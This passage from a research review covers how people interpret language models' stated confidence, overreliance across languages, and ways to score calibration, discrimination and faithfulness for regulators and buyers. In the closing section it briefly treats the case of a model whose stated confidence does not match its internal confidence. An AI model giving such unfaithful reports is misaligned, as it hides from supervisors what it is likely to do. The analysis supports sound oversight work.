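Even a perfect trustworthiness score for a model would not measure how well people judge its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. Their internal confidence, taken from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

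In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied in length. People were more confident when the wording was more certain, and also when the explanation was longer. The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's ratings were better calibrated and discriminated better in these cases, because the internal confidence was informative. Their own answers didn't become more accurate, since knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone without a better one. They had chosen the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model.

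People also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Participants generally tolerated low confidence in a right answer but considered high confidence in a wrong one a serious failure, which fits the lopsided penalties in BAS.

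The same team ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults, who saw a chatbot's answer with no label or with one of several, such as "85%" or "30%" confidence. The labels slightly affected how people judged the chatbot, but only until they learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

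Stated confidence can also affect how much people trust themselves. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, and its certainty affected their confidence more than whether its advice was correct. Where uncertainty is marked also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that people agreed with the AI more often when uncertainty was marked on individual tokens. Marking it on the relations within an answer was meant to encourage caution, but people then followed fewer links and ran fewer web searches.

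Hedging can also lower users' trust without helping them tell which answers to trust. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedged answers made users less confident and less likely to accept the AI's suggestions, but no more accurate.

Readers' responses can have a large enough effect to change a ranking. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o answer the same exam questions in several languages, using phrases that expressed certainty or doubt. They then showed bilingual people the beginnings of answers to hard geography questions, such as "I think it's…", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The paper defines overreliance risk as the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong multiplied by the share of strongly worded answers that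 people relied on.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strongly worded answers that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o did worse in French than in the other three languages when judged by its wording alone. When readers' behaviour was included, the risk was highest in Japanese, where people also relied more on hedged answers than they did in English. Multiplying the two measures gives a rough estimate of risk, because it assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally and leaves out how often the model uses strong wording. Still, Rathi and colleagues show that a score calculated from a model's output alone can rank the risks in the wrong order.

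### Minimum standards, profiles and scores for one use

A regulator could set a minimum standard for each dimension instead of averaging them. If it required an ECE of at most 0.1 and an AUROC of at least 0.65, only Model 2 would pass. Without the AUROC requirement, Model 3 would pass too. Minimum standards stop a good score on one dimension from making up for a poor score on another, but they can be impossible to meet together. Because Models 1 to 3 are internally overconfident, their ECE and faithfulness gap must add up to at least 0.2. If the regulator also required a faithfulness gap below 0.05, changing only their stated confidence would not be enough for any of them to pass.

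With a pass mark, small differences can also decide whether a model passes. In Meyer and colleagues' test, DeepSeek Flash would have met an ECE limit of 0.1 when it stated its confidence with the answer, but not when it did so afterwards. A standard therefore has to specify the prompt, the questions and a margin for error.

Using a model's lowest score as its overall score also rules out compensation. But all four models in the worked case have a lowest score of 0.8, even though Model 4 is less consistent and less faithful than Model 1, and no better calibrated. This method discards all the other scores, and its result depends heavily on whether the scales are comparable.

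A published profile reports each result separately. The OECD handbook shows several designs, including radar charts and tables shaded by performance. Finland leads the Technology Achievement Index with a score of 74 out of 100, but its profile shows a score of only 19 for patents. A profile of a language model would need to name the internal signal its faithfulness score is based on, and to report discrimination separately from calibration. A profile leaves the buyer to decide which results matter, which is a disadvantage if the buyer doesn't know how they bear on the intended use.

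A score for each use does that work for them.

| Use | What to measure | Result in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or discarding answers automatically | Average gain at the user's own threshold | Model 2 is best or joint best at every threshold |
| Choosing which answers to check | Errors found within the time available | Checking 50 of 100 answers finds 35 of the 50 errors with Models 1 and 2, and about 25 with Model 3 |
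| Advising people | Quality of the decisions people make with the model | Unknown without testing people |
| Oversight of the model itself | Match between the report and a named internal signal, with causal tests | Model 1 has no gap, and Models 2 and 3 have a gap of 0.2 |

The best model differs between rows. For choosing which answers to check, Model 1's overconfidence does no harm, because only the order of its reports matters. Meyer and colleagues recommend this use in particular, treating confidence as a trigger for outside verification rather than as evidence that an answer is true. For oversight, a supervisor wants to see Model 1's overconfidence. If a model acts on its internal confidence, the supervisor can tell from a faithful report of 90% that it is likely to go ahead, which Model 2's more accurate 70% would hide.

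An organisation can justify a single score if it knows how often it will use a model for each purpose and what the outcomes are worth. It can then add up the expected gains, using weights based on its own costs. A company that sorts invoices automatically could do this fairly easily. A regulator would find it much harder, because it would have to put a value on unfaithful reports and predict how millions of different readers will respond to "90% sure".
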